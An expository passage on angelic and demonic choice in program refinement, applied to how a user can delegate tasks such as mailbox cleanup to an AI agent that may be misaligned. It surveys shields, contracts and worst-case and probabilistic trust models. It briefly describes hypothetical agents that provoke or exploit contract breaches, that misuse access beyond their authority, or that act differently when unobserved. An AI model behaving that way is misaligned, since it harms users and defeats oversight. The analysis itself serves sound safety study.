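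| The outage occurs, the agent sees it and then picks a site | whichever site is down, the agent can pick the other | true |

The agent has the same two options and the same good intentions in both rows. But in the first row it has no winning strategy, and a more capable agent wouldn't have one either.

Now suppose that the outage comes first but the agent can't see it. The events happen in the order of the second row, but the agent's prospects are those of the first. An analyst could easily get this wrong, because a strategy in Back and von Wright's game may depend on the complete state, including details a real agent can't observe. In this example the analyst can correct the mistake by placing the agent's choice before the outage. Longer tasks, in which the agent learns some facts and not others, need a theory of games with *imperfect information*. *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of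 Imperfect Information* (De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, 2006) gives the example of a controller whose sensor measures temperature only to within one degree. Each reading is consistent with many possible states, so the controller has to find an action that works in all of them.

The user can repair the backup task by letting the agent test a site before it sends anything, which makes the hidden outage visible. The user can also let the agent send a copy to both sites. The agent then wins in either order, because one copy is bound to arrive.

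Sometimes the order of the choices makes no difference, but one has to do the calculation to find out. In another of the textbook's exercises, the demon picks one of the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 1}, and the angel then picks a number from that pair. In a companion exercise, the angel picks the pair and the demon picks the number. The angel can avoid 2 in both games, in the first because every pair contains another number, and in the second by picking {3, 1}. The two games are equivalent for every goal, because the angel can win either one exactly when at least two of the three numbers are acceptable.

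### An AI as ally and as demon

The calculus gives its angel everything it needs to win whenever a winning strategy exists. A real AI agent in the angel's place has to get the same things from somewhere. Three conditions follow, and the angelic reading needs all of them:

- The AI shares the goal. If developers trained an agent to free as much space as possible, it may delete the oldest mail because that frees 5 GB, even though it has noticed the document there.
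- It knows the relevant part of the state, which in the mailbox includes where the document is.
- It can find the good option. With three options this is easy. If the only safe plan is one particular sequence of twenty steps, an agent may have the right goal and all the facts and still miss it.

Meeting two of these conditions doesn't make up for failing the third. A very capable agent with the wrong goal may find the bad option faster, and a perfectly loyal agent without the facts has to choose blindly, like the one that had to pick a backup site. Whether an agent meets the conditions also depends on the task. The same agent might meet all three when it sorts newsletters but fail the second when it deletes old mail, so it can make sense to treat it as an ally for one choice and as a demon for the other.

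An AI in the demon's role doesn't have to meet any condition for the guarantee to hold. A winning strategy against a demon works against every sequence of moves that the rules allow, including those of an agent that picks at random, misreads the instructions or tries hard to help.

The converse is false. When all three mailbox options are available and the user's plan relies on an ally, the plan works if the agent is as good as the user thinks. But an agent that picked among the options with equal probability would lose the document one time in three, and a mistaken agent could lose it every time. The angelic calculation accounts for neither possibility.

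Many AI agents will be neither exactly angelic nor exactly demonic. An agent may have aims, given to it by its developer or another customer, that partly agree with the user's. Treating it as a demon rules out arrangements that would suit both sides. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, study games in which each of two players has its own winning condition, so one can win without the other losing. They compute contracts made up of an assumption and a guarantee for each player. This method needs an exact statement of what the other player wants, which a user of an AI agent seldom has.

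### When a breach counts as success

The calculus is a poor fit for delegation to an AI in one important respect. If the other agent breaches the contract, our agent counts as having satisfied it, whatever the goal. This rule is sensible for deciding who is at fault but bad for deciding whether the user is safe, because a user whose AI agent deletes the document has still lost it, even when the AI is clearly to blame.

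The mailbox example shows how misleading the result can be. The goal is again that the agent frees at least 3 GB and the document still exists. The AI may choose A, B or C, and the user doesn't trust it, so the choice is demonic. The calculation gives "false" because option C loses the document. Now the user adds an obligation to the contract that the AI must have kept the document after its choice. An obligation on the other agent works as an assumption in the user's favour, so the goal before that point becomes "*if* the document exists, then 3 GB are free and the document exists". All three options meet this condition, so the calculation now gives "true", but C meets it only because losing the document makes the "if" part false.

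| How the user rules out losing the document | Weakest precondition |
|---|---|
| only by including it in the goal | false |
| by also making it an obligation of the AI | true |
| by blocking option C | the document exists at the start |

The second row gives the user someone to blame but no protection, because the AI can still do exactly what it could do before. The row looks like the best of the three because it formally guarantees success from every starting state, including those in which the document is already missing.

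Back and von Wright state explicitly that a total breach by the other agent has the same effect as an impossible assumption by ours. An impossible assumption is the miracle, which is also the result when a demon has no options left. The calculus therefore gives the same value to a move the AI is unable to make and a move it has promised not to make. The two may be equivalent for a program already proved correct. But an AI agent that has only received an instruction can break it, and how often agents do so is a question for experiments.

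A demonic analysis therefore protects the user in two situations. In the first, something other than the AI enforces the limits, such as a mail server that refuses to delete protected messages. In the second, the analyst lists everything the AI is technically able to do, including actions outside its *authority* (what the user has permitted), and shows that every option is acceptable. If the AI has the account password, its options include forwarding mail to strangers and changing the password, even though the contract mentions neither.

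A less obvious breach is never finishing. When a contract contains a repeated step, Back and colleagues make one agent responsible for ending the repetition, and that agent breaches the contract if the repetition never ends. If that agent is an untrusted AI that reorganises the mailbox forever, the user formally succeeds.

Some theories of contracts don't assume that participants will keep them. In *On the realizability of contracts in dishonest systems* (Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino, 2012), participants can break a contract after agreeing to it, and the others can ask whether a participant has fulfilled it. If an AI breaks a contract by deleting a document, knowing about the breach can help the user decide what to do next, but it doesn't restore the document.

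The rule also causes trouble when the AI is an ally. Since the angel wins if the demon breaches the contract, an allied agent can satisfy the formal statement by making someone else breach it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses this problem for programs generated automatically from a specification. In its example, a coach promises a team's owners a victory, provided that no player gets injured during the match. The coach can work hard to win, or can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

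The technical example has the same form. A system must answer every request in the next step. It may assume that requests never stop coming and that nobody makes a new request before the last one has been answered. If the system never answers, the other side must break one of these assumptions after its first request, either by asking again too early or by no longer asking. The specification requires the guarantees only if the assumptions hold, so the system satisfies it without answering any requests. A mailbox agent whose contract assumes room in the backup could do something similar by filling the backup with junk.

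Even an agent that doesn't provoke a breach may take advantage of one. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption is false and the system may stop serving planes altogether. Everyone would prefer it to respond a little more slowly or turn one plane away.

Their list of what a good system should do therefore goes beyond correctness. The system should do as well as it can when assumptions fail, keep trying when it can't guarantee success but might still succeed, and where possible help the other side keep its part of the agreement. Each existing method they reviewed fell short on at least one of these points. A useful check is to swap the roles and ask whether the other side could keep the assumptions whatever the system did. If so, the system can't win by making the assumptions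 fail. Bloem and colleagues call this condition rather strong, and many reasonable specifications won't meet it.

A user who delegates to an AI should therefore put what really matters into the goal itself, where no breach or failed assumption can excuse its loss, and use obligations to decide who was at fault.

### Safety against every choice, performance by skill

A user who treats an AI as a pure demon needs every option to be equally good, and so gains nothing from the AI's judgement. Treating it as a pure ally makes the whole result depend on that judgement. In many tasks, though, the user needs certainty about only part of the result. The user can then treat the same choice as demonic for the safety conditions, which must hold for every option the AI may take, and as angelic for the rest, where the quality of the result depends on the AI's skill.

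In the mailbox example, suppose the user must keep the document and would like to free 4 GB. With options A and B allowed and C blocked, the demonic calculation for "the document exists" succeeds, so the document is safe whichever option the agent takes. The angelic calculation for "at least 4 GB free" also succeeds, because option A frees 4 GB. If the agent chooses badly and takes option B, the user gets only 3 GB but still has the document. Blocking option C means the user can't free 5 GB, but no longer has to trust the agent with the document.

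Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, arrived at the same division of labour. They usually describe it as a game between a system and its environment, so the connection with angelic and demonic choice is an interpretation. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) wanted a robot to obey fixed rules while learning preferences that nobody had written down, such as those of its operator. In their method, a program first computes a *permissive strategy*, which allows several actions in each situation and satisfies the rules whatever the environment does. A learning algorithm then looks for the most rewarding behaviour within that strategy, so it can't break the rules even if it learns badly.

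Wen and colleagues also found a limit to their method. Suppose that a robot must eventually leave a room but earns 10 points for every step it stays. It can always earn more by staying one step longer, but it breaks the rule if it stays forever, so no strategy with a finite memory is optimal. They prove that their method finds an optimal strategy for some kinds of rules. For other kinds, the robot still obeys the rules but may miss the best behaviour.

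*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) turns the permissive strategy into a separate component, called a *shield*, between the learner and its environment. One type of shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. Another type replaces the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe. The learner can be a black box and need not be designed to work with a shield.

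One example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unspecified way, and the learner's job is to keep energy use low.

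The shield must act early, because by the time the tank is nearly full it may be too late to close the valve. Once opened, the valve stays open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is safe, but from 94 it can reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the valve closes, the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level is at least 4 litres. Between these limits the learner is free to look for the setting that saves the most energy.

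To compute such limits in general, a program builds a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the system picks the next action. The program then finds all the states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another such state. For the water tank, the game has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

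The environment is treated as demonic throughout. When the program searches for safe states, it requires only one safe continuation, which is an angelic reading. This reading is justified because the shield can force that continuation. Within the model, the shield has the right goal, can observe the relevant state and has already computed the answer. For safety, the learner's choice among the remaining actions is treated as demonic. Whether the energy bill is low depends on the learner's skill.

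Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In a driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation of the two safety rules and didn't change the learner's performance. In the water tank, learners found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related benefit in a grid world where an opponent chases the agent. The researchers computed the shield against the worst the opponent could do, so the agent could concentrate on reaching its goal instead of learning by trial and error how to escape.

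A shield doesn't make the learner safe. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the learner receives the reward for the replacement, the learner has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. Punishing such proposals helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner's final policy may still include unsafe actions. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. An agent that has never acted unsafely behind a shield may therefore do so once someone removes it.

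*Follow the STARs* (2025) points out a practical advantage of keeping the safety rules separate from the learning process. When engineers build the rules into learning, they have to retrain the policy whenever the rules or the rewards change, but they can place a shield around a policy that has already been learned.

### What a shield needs to know

The shield needs a model of what each action can lead to in order to forbid the right ones. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main drawback of their approach, and they argue it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation. The model can be rough. The water tank model contains the possible flow rates and nothing about heating. But it has to include everything that might happen. If a pipe could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres might flood the tank. The breach problem returns in another form,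 because when the environment does something the model excludes, the system counts as having won the game and the guarantee no longer holds.

A water tank has a few variables and known limits, but an AI agent with access to email, files and a web browser can cause harm in far more ways, and nobody has a complete model of them. The method is easier to apply to a narrow condition that a program can check, such as "no message in this folder disappears", than to a broad one such as "nothing the user would regret".

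How much freedom a shield can leave the agent also depends on the kind of requirement. A *safety* requirement demands that something bad never happens, and for such requirements the shield can permit every winning strategy. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) does this by forbidding every move from a state where the system can still win to one where it can't, and allowing everything else. The time needed to compute this grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves. It is harder to leave the agent all its good options when the requirement is that something good keeps happening. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026), which covers games where both players move at the same time, gives an example in which a player must return to a certain state again and again, and the computed set of permitted strategies leaves out some that would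 have won.

Safety requirements alone don't ensure that the agent completes its task. An agent that never touches the mailbox will never lose the document, so it meets the shield's requirements, but the user still has no free space. In the mixed reading, progress depends on the agent.

Often no action is completely safe, and the user can ask only that the risk stay below some limit. A shield for absolute safety never interferes with an agent that is already safe, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that, within its framework, no shield that guarantees a probabilistic limit can have this property.

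Suppose a coin toss sends an agent left or right, and on each side it can take a shortcut that fails 8% of the time. The user accepts a total risk of 5%. An agent that takes the shortcut on only one side has a risk of 4%, because it goes to that side half the time. An agent that takes it on both sides has a risk of 8%, which is over the limit. A shield that uses only the agent's current position can't distinguish these agents. If it allows the shortcut on both sides, an agent can exceed the limit, and if it blocks the shortcut on either side, it interferes with an agent that was safe.

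*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more favourable result in a different framework, where its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. The coin-toss example suggests one way the two results could be compatible, since a shield that considered the agent's whole policy could tell the three agents apart. The paper also addresses the problem that the engineers may not know the exact probabilities. Its shield works with a range of possible values and guarantees safety for the worst of them. The researchers estimate the ranges from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty. As the number of samples grows, the shield still guarantees safety and the agent recovers strong performance.

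*ProSh* (2025) uses a *backup critic*, a learned estimate of risk, instead of a model of the environment. Its formal guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, so the user has to trust the critic rather than the agent that picks the actions.

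## Models of partial trust: probabilities and weighted best and worst cases

A user who accepts a 5% risk, as in the coin-toss example, doesn't require certainty. Weakest preconditions can't express this tolerance, because they give the result "false" both for an agent that loses the document once in a million tasks and for one that loses it every time. The calculation has to produce a number to distinguish the two agents.

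### Numbers in place of true and false

McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, describe how Dexter Kozen extended Dijkstra's method to programs that make random choices. "True" becomes 1 and "false" becomes 0, and working backwards through the program gives the probability that it reaches its goal. If the goal is instead a quantity, such as the number of gigabytes freed, the calculation gives its *expected value*, the average over many runs.

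Kozen replaced demonic choice with random choice. McIver and Morgan put demonic choice back, so that one program can contain both. McIver and Morgan (2001), in *Demonic, angelic and unbounded probabilistic choices in sequential programs*, had already shown that angelic choice fits into the same system. The rules are short:

| Choice between S and T | Value |
|---|---|
| random, taking S with probability p | p × (value of S) + (1 − p) × (value of T) |
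| demonic | the smaller of the two values |
| angelic | the larger of the two values |

If the only values are 0 and 1, taking the smaller is the same as "and", and taking the larger is the same as "or". The earlier rules are therefore a special case.

Theorists use both the angelic and the demonic reading. *J-P* (2024), a technical report, gives a version of the calculus for each. Ong and Kozen (2026), in *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism*, observe that earlier work mostly used the demonic reading, and they use the angelic one instead.

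The order of moves matters here, as it did for the backup sites, and probabilities let us measure how much. In one of McIver and Morgan's examples, a program tosses a coin that lands heads, say, 70% of the time, a demon sets a second coin, and the user wants the two to match. If the demon moves after the toss, it can always prevent a match, so the probability of a match is 0. If it has to move first, its best choice is tails, which leaves a 30% chance of a match.

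The result also depends on what the chooser can see. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) analyses the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three curtains, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. If the contestant's choices are angelic, the highest chance of winning is 2/3, achieved by switching. In the paper's program, the contestant decides whether to switch before the prize is placed. If that decision came last, an angelic contestant could use the prize's location, which no real contestant can see, and would win every time.

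### The mailbox with a 1% chance of a bad choice

Suppose the user believes the mailbox agent picks option C, which loses the document, 1% of the time and otherwise picks A or B. The goal is still 3 GB of free space and a surviving document. A and B each have value 1, and C has value 0.

| How the agent chooses | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| angelic | largest of 1, 1 and 0 | 1 |
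| C with probability 1%, otherwise A or B | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 | 0.99 |
| demonic | smallest of 1, 1 and 0 | 0 |

The user doesn't need to know how the agent divides the other 99% between A and B. That part of the choice can stay demonic, since both options are acceptable.

A weighted average is never below the smallest value or above the largest. Replacing a demonic choice with a random one, or a random choice with an angelic one, is therefore a refinement. The calculus provides no way to check the 1% figure or a declaration that the agent is trustworthy.

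A user who doesn't know the exact probability can give a range. McIver and Morgan describe a "capricious coin" that lands heads with a probability of at least 1/3 and tails with a probability of at least 1/3, while a demon controls the remaining 1/3. If the mailbox agent picks C at most 5% of the time, success has a probability of at least 0.95. A limit of 0% has the same effect as blocking C, a limit of 100% restores full demonic choice, and each limit in between gives its own guarantee.

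Small risks add up over many tasks. If the 1% risk applies independently to each of 100 mailboxes, the chance that every document survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Independence may be a poor assumption for copies of one AI model, because they can all make the same mistake.

How bad a mistake is matters as well as how probable it is. If each gigabyte is worth 1 point and the document is worth 100, C is worth 5 − 100 = −95. An agent that picks A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time then has an expected value of 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 95, or about 3, which is roughly the same as always picking B. If the document is worth 1,000 points, the expected value drops to about −6, and the user would do better to leave the mailbox alone.

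### Choosing without a probability

A user with no basis for a figure such as 1% can use the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the arrangement with the best worst case. When the document is worth 100 points, delegating all three options has a worst case of −95, leaving the mailbox alone is worth 0, and delegating with C blocked is worth at least 3. Under this rule, the user therefore delegates with C blocked. In refinement calculus terms, the user makes an angelic choice of arrangement and the agent then makes a demonic choice within it.

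The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker gives the worst case a weight η (the Greek letter eta), between 0 and 1, and gives the best case the remaining weight:

value = η × worst case + (1 − η) × best case

A weight of 1 gives the maximin rule, which is the demonic reading, and a weight of 0 gives the angelic reading. Delegating all three mailbox options has the value 4 − 99η, so it is better than leaving the mailbox alone only if η is below about 0.04.

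The weight η expresses how cautious the user wants to be, although it looks like a probability. Learning that an agent makes fewer mistakes would lower the probability of C without giving the user any reason to change η. A weakness of the rule is that, as long as C remains possible, an agent that picks it once in a million tasks gets the same score as one that picks it half the time.

Another approach uses probabilities but doesn't require a single figure for each event. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. For either urn, people usually value a bet that pays $100 on red the same as one that pays $100 on black, but they value both bets less when the mixture is unknown. No single probability of red can explain this, because it would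 make the values of the two bets add up to $100 for either urn.

A set of probabilities can represent caution about unknown odds. If the unknown urn might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, a cautious person values each bet by its own worst case, so bets on red and on black are worth $40 each. Kosoy notes that this rule has the same mathematical form as a game against an opponent, although the "opponent" only represents caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify. The demon in a correctness proof represents much the same thing.

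Kosoy and Alex Appel developed this idea into *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making that Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). Their 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a way to fix a problem in Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis it considers about the world, and updates it as evidence comes in. The best guarantees for this method require the true hypothesis to be among those the agent considers. But the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so any manageable set of hypotheses is unlikely to include an exact description of the world.

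An infra-Bayesian agent can assign weights to some hypotheses and average over them, and can leave others unweighted and assume the worst case among them. It then takes the action with the highest resulting value. These three operations match random, demonic and angelic choice, respectively, although the theory wasn't designed for program correctness.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind. In one test, it repeatedly chooses between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process picks new probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first lever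 has been paying more, because those payouts could be a lure.

### Delegating to an AI that may be a friend or a foe

Blocking option C was easy because the user knew it was bad. In many tasks, whether an option is good or bad depends on information that the AI has and the user lacks. The economists Fudenberg and Liang analyse this situation in *Friend or Foe* (2026).

In the model, a designer has to decide who in a population should receive a treatment. Treating a person who benefits is worth 1, treating a person who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving someone untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group (an age group, for example) would benefit, but not which people. An AI may be able to identify them from further data, such as medical images or clinical notes. The AI's objective is either the same as the designer's or exactly the opposite, and the designer doesn't know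 which.

The designer has two instruments. The first is the *treatment rate*, the share of each group that the AI must treat. The designer fixes the rate, and the AI picks the people. An auditor can check the rate even if nobody can check the individual decisions. The second is a limit on the AI's inputs. By withholding or blurring data, the designer sets a lower and an upper bound on the chance of benefit that the AI can infer from the data for any person.

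Each design has a best-case payoff, with an aligned AI and helpful data, and a worst-case payoff, with a misaligned AI and data that help it do harm. These are an angelic and a demonic reading of the same latitude, though Fudenberg and Liang don't use those terms. They combine the two payoffs with Hurwicz's weight η. Their AI always knows exactly how the data relate to the outcome, so of the three conditions for an ally (a shared goal, knowledge and the ability to find the good option), only the shared goal is in doubt.

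At the *distrust point*, the AI has no influence, and the designer treats everyone in a group if more than half would benefit and no one otherwise. At the *reliance point*, the designer sets the rate that gives an aligned AI the most scope to help. With unrestricted inputs, that rate equals the share of people who would benefit.

Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 would benefit from treatment. Under distrust, the payoff is 0. Under reliance, the AI treats 50 people. An aligned AI picks the 50 who would benefit, and a misaligned AI picks the other 50.

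Now take a group of 100 in which 80 would benefit. Treating everyone gives 80 − 20 = 60. Under reliance, the AI treats 80 people and exempts 20. An aligned AI exempts the 20 who would be worse off, for a payoff of 80. A misaligned AI exempts 20 who would benefit, which leaves 60 good treatments and 20 bad ones, for a payoff of 40. Per person, the results are:

| Share who would benefit | Distrust | Reliance, best case | Reliance, worst case |
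|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The fixed rate protects the designer. Without it, a misaligned AI could treat only the 20 people in the second group who don't benefit, and the payoff would be −0.2 instead of 0.4.

In both groups, relying on the AI can gain as much as it can lose, 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds for every group when inputs are unrestricted. Within a group, the best available combinations of worst and best case form a straight line between the distrust point and the reliance point. For example, treating 90 people in the second group gives 0.7 at best and 0.5 at worst, halfway along the line. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore distrust the AI in every group, and one who gives it less than half should rely on the AI in every group. Changing the treatment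 rate changes the size of the possible gain and loss, but the two remain equal.

Limits on inputs can improve this exchange. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment, or 40 people in a group of 90, and the worst case has a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted inputs, the AI treats 40 people, and the payoff is 40 in the best case and −40 in the worst. The weighted value is −10, so distrusting the AI, which has a value of 0, is better.

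Suppose instead that the data can show that someone is certain to benefit, but can never show that anyone's chance of benefiting is below 1/3. The best number of people to pick is now 15. An aligned AI picks 15 people who all benefit, for a payoff of 15. At worst, a misaligned AI picks 15 people of whom a third benefit, for a payoff of 5 − 10 = −5. The designer now stands to gain three points for each point at risk, and the weighted value is 2.5.

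The limits are asymmetric because the AI's job depends on the group. When most people wouldn't benefit, the default is to treat no one, and the AI's job is to find exceptions. The designer should allow data that identify clear cases of benefit but may need to restrict data that identify clear cases of harm, since a misaligned AI would use those to choose whom to harm. When most people would benefit, the AI's job is to find people to exempt, and the advice is reversed. In a group of 90 where 72 would benefit, treating everyone gives a payoff of 54. If the data can reveal certain harm but never put anyone's chance of benefit above 90%, and the AI exempts 10 people, the payoff is 64 at best and 46 at worst, a gain of 10 or a loss of 8.

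The same reasoning determines which groups to delegate. In a group where few would benefit, the lower bound can't exceed the group's average, because some people must be at or below that average. If the average is 4/9, raising the bound towards it can bring the exchange close to nine points of possible gain for each point of possible loss, but if the average is 1/10, the limit is 1.25 points of gain. Delegation therefore starts with the groups whose share of beneficiaries is closest to one half, where the designer is least sure what to do, and extends to groups further from one half as the designer becomes less cautious.

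Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 would benefit. By their formulas, the designer stops relying on the AI for the 1/10 group when the weight η reaches about 0.56, for the 7/10 group at about 0.71, and for the 4/9 group at about 0.9.

The dividing line is one half only because a good treatment helps as much as a bad one harms. If "treatment" means deleting a message, and a wrong deletion does three times as much harm as a right one does good, deletion is worthwhile only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. Fudenberg and Liang extend the ordering to unequal benefits and harms by using a rescaled distance from the new line, but they leave out groups that fall between one half and a new line above it.

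The model covers a single decision and an AI that is entirely for or entirely against the designer. It also assumes that the designer can tune the AI's data to any chosen bounds. This assumption is plausible for a hospital system that receives only selected records, but much less plausible for an agent with a web browser, which can look up what the designer withheld.

### When imperfect alignment is good enough

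Fudenberg and Liang's designer never assigns a probability to misalignment. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the user has probabilities for what the agent believes, wants and can do. They ask when delegating has a higher expected value than deciding alone.

Whether delegation is rational depends on how much the user delegates. Kevin Dorst and colleagues had already proved that handing over every possible decision to an agent with the same values is rational only if the user has *total trust* in the agent. This means that whenever the user learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the user must come to expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the values may differ, the user must also come to agree with the agent's preferences after learning what it believes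 and wants. Few real agents would meet that standard.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability, and Alice may open it or leave it closed. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so on her own she leaves it closed. Bob can decide for her. He first looks into another box and learns one value that hers doesn't contain.

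If Bob cared about money exactly as Alice does, he would open the box only after ruling out the $400 loss, and she would gain about $29 on average. But to Bob, a $400 loss is only four times as bad as a $25 loss, so he also opens the box after ruling out the $25 loss. This sometimes costs Alice $400 and lowers her average gain to about $23. She still gains on average because his information is worth more to her than the difference in their values costs her.

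In the original version, Alice also pays Bob $50, and under Herrmann and colleagues' scoring method, she should still delegate. That is a financial mistake, because the fee is more than Bob earns for her. Their score counts avoided losses as gains, and the fee makes those losses look larger. The general point still holds if the fee is below $23.

Better information doesn't always make up for different values. In another example, the box contains −$5, $3 or $8, and Alice would gain $2 on average by always opening it. Bob again has better information, but he values every result either 4 more or 3 less than she does. If he decides, she gains about $1.92 on average.

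Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's *reach*, the range of problems and options available to it. An agent with the same beliefs and values as the user can be worth using because it has better options. Reach can also do harm if it includes worse options, as when a mailbox agent has the account password. In an extreme case, delegation is worthwhile even if the agent tries to minimise the user's payoff, because its worst option is better than the user's best. Here the expected-value approach and the demonic reading both support delegation.

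They give different answers for the $400 box. Without a fee, Alice should let Bob decide under the expected-value approach, because she gains $23 on average. Under the maximin rule, she should refuse, because she loses $400 in one case out of twelve if Bob decides and nothing if the box stays closed. Under Hurwicz's rule, she should accept if she gives the worst case a weight below 0.36.

### How much worst-case caution costs

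The main objection to worst-case analysis is that it rules out too much useful delegation. An agent that can send email can send the wrong email, and one that can edit files can ruin them. If one unacceptable option is enough to reject an arrangement, a user may have to reject nearly every useful agent, including those that would almost never take the bad option.

Defenders of assuming the worst case argue that it gives certainty, and also that the probabilities needed for the alternative are hard to justify. A user seldom has grounds for saying that an AI is 99% likely to share the user's goals. Good behaviour in the past is weak evidence if the AI might behave differently when the stakes change or when nobody is checking.

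Aryal and colleagues measured both kinds of loss in a second test. One of two levers gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the better lever also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and assumes the worst. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a probability of being in one and take the action that looks best on average. *Regret* is the expected reward an agent misses compared with one that knows which world it is in.

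| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution lowered the score by about 39 points when the world was usually safe, while badly misplaced confidence lowered it by about 600 when the world was usually risky. These figures only partly support the defenders, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 10 points instead of 1,000, misplaced confidence would have lowered the score far less.

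Worst-case analysis also depends on assumptions, because someone has to decide which possibilities to include. Including every possibility rules out almost every action, while leaving out the actual danger gives a false guarantee, as when a shield's model omits a faulty pipe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that in their test with ranges of payouts, a Bayesian agent that treated all values in the ranges as equally likely would have pulled the same lever as their agent.

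A user can sometimes avoid the dispute, because the decision may depend only on whether the probability is below some limit. In the mailbox example with a document worth 100 points, an agent that otherwise picks A is worth using if it picks C fewer than 4 times in 99, or about 4% of the time. About 75 trials without a mistake are enough to support a rate below that limit with 95% confidence, if the trials are independent and resemble the real task. If the document is worth 10,000 points, the limit falls to about 0.04% and the user needs about 7,500 trials without a mistake, whereas blocking option C requires no trials. Herrmann and colleagues likewise expect trial and error to help less as the stakes rise.

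## Systems that search for the model's best choice

Blocking option C protects the mailbox user from a bad choice by the agent. Software can also implement the angelic reading by backtracking, as Floyd's method did for the eight queens. It marks the open choice, tries the options and keeps one that passes a check. For the mailbox, it could try each of the three options on its own throwaway copy, and then apply to the real mailbox an option that freed 3 GB and kept the document.

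This method has a new use with language models, because a model's answers to the same question often vary widely in quality.

### Angels in programming and planning

*Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* (Barman, Bodík and colleagues, 2010) uses angelic choice as a stand-in for code that a programmer hasn't written yet. Its *choose* operator supplies a value that lets the program finish without failing any of its checks, if such a value exists. The computer finds this value by backtracking or with a constraint solver. The programmer then looks for a rule behind the successful runs and replaces each *choose* with ordinary code.

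One example is a puzzle of Dijkstra's, in which a program must sort a row of red, white and blue pebbles into the order of the Dutch flag. The program may only swap pebbles and may look at each pebble's colour at most once. The first version swaps any two pebbles any number of times and leaves every choice to the angel. It had thousands of successful runs on a single row of seven pebbles. The programmer next made the program move along the row from left to right, sending red pebbles to the left end and blue ones to the right. This version had no successful runs, because a swap could bring a blue pebble into the current position, and the program then moved on and never came back to it. So the programmer let the angel choose whether to move on after a swap. The programmer found the missing rule in the successful runs, where the angel stayed at the same position exactly when the pebble it had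 just swapped away was blue.

Many successful runs are of no use to the programmer, because an angel that can look ahead may reach the goal through moves that suit one particular row and follow no general rule. Barman and colleagues call this "abusing" its clairvoyance, and they add further checks to rule such runs out. They also have to retest the program after each step, since taking options away from an angel can remove the only good one. *Implementing angelic nondeterminism* approaches the same task through proof, with rules for turning angelic choices into demonic ones or into ordinary code.

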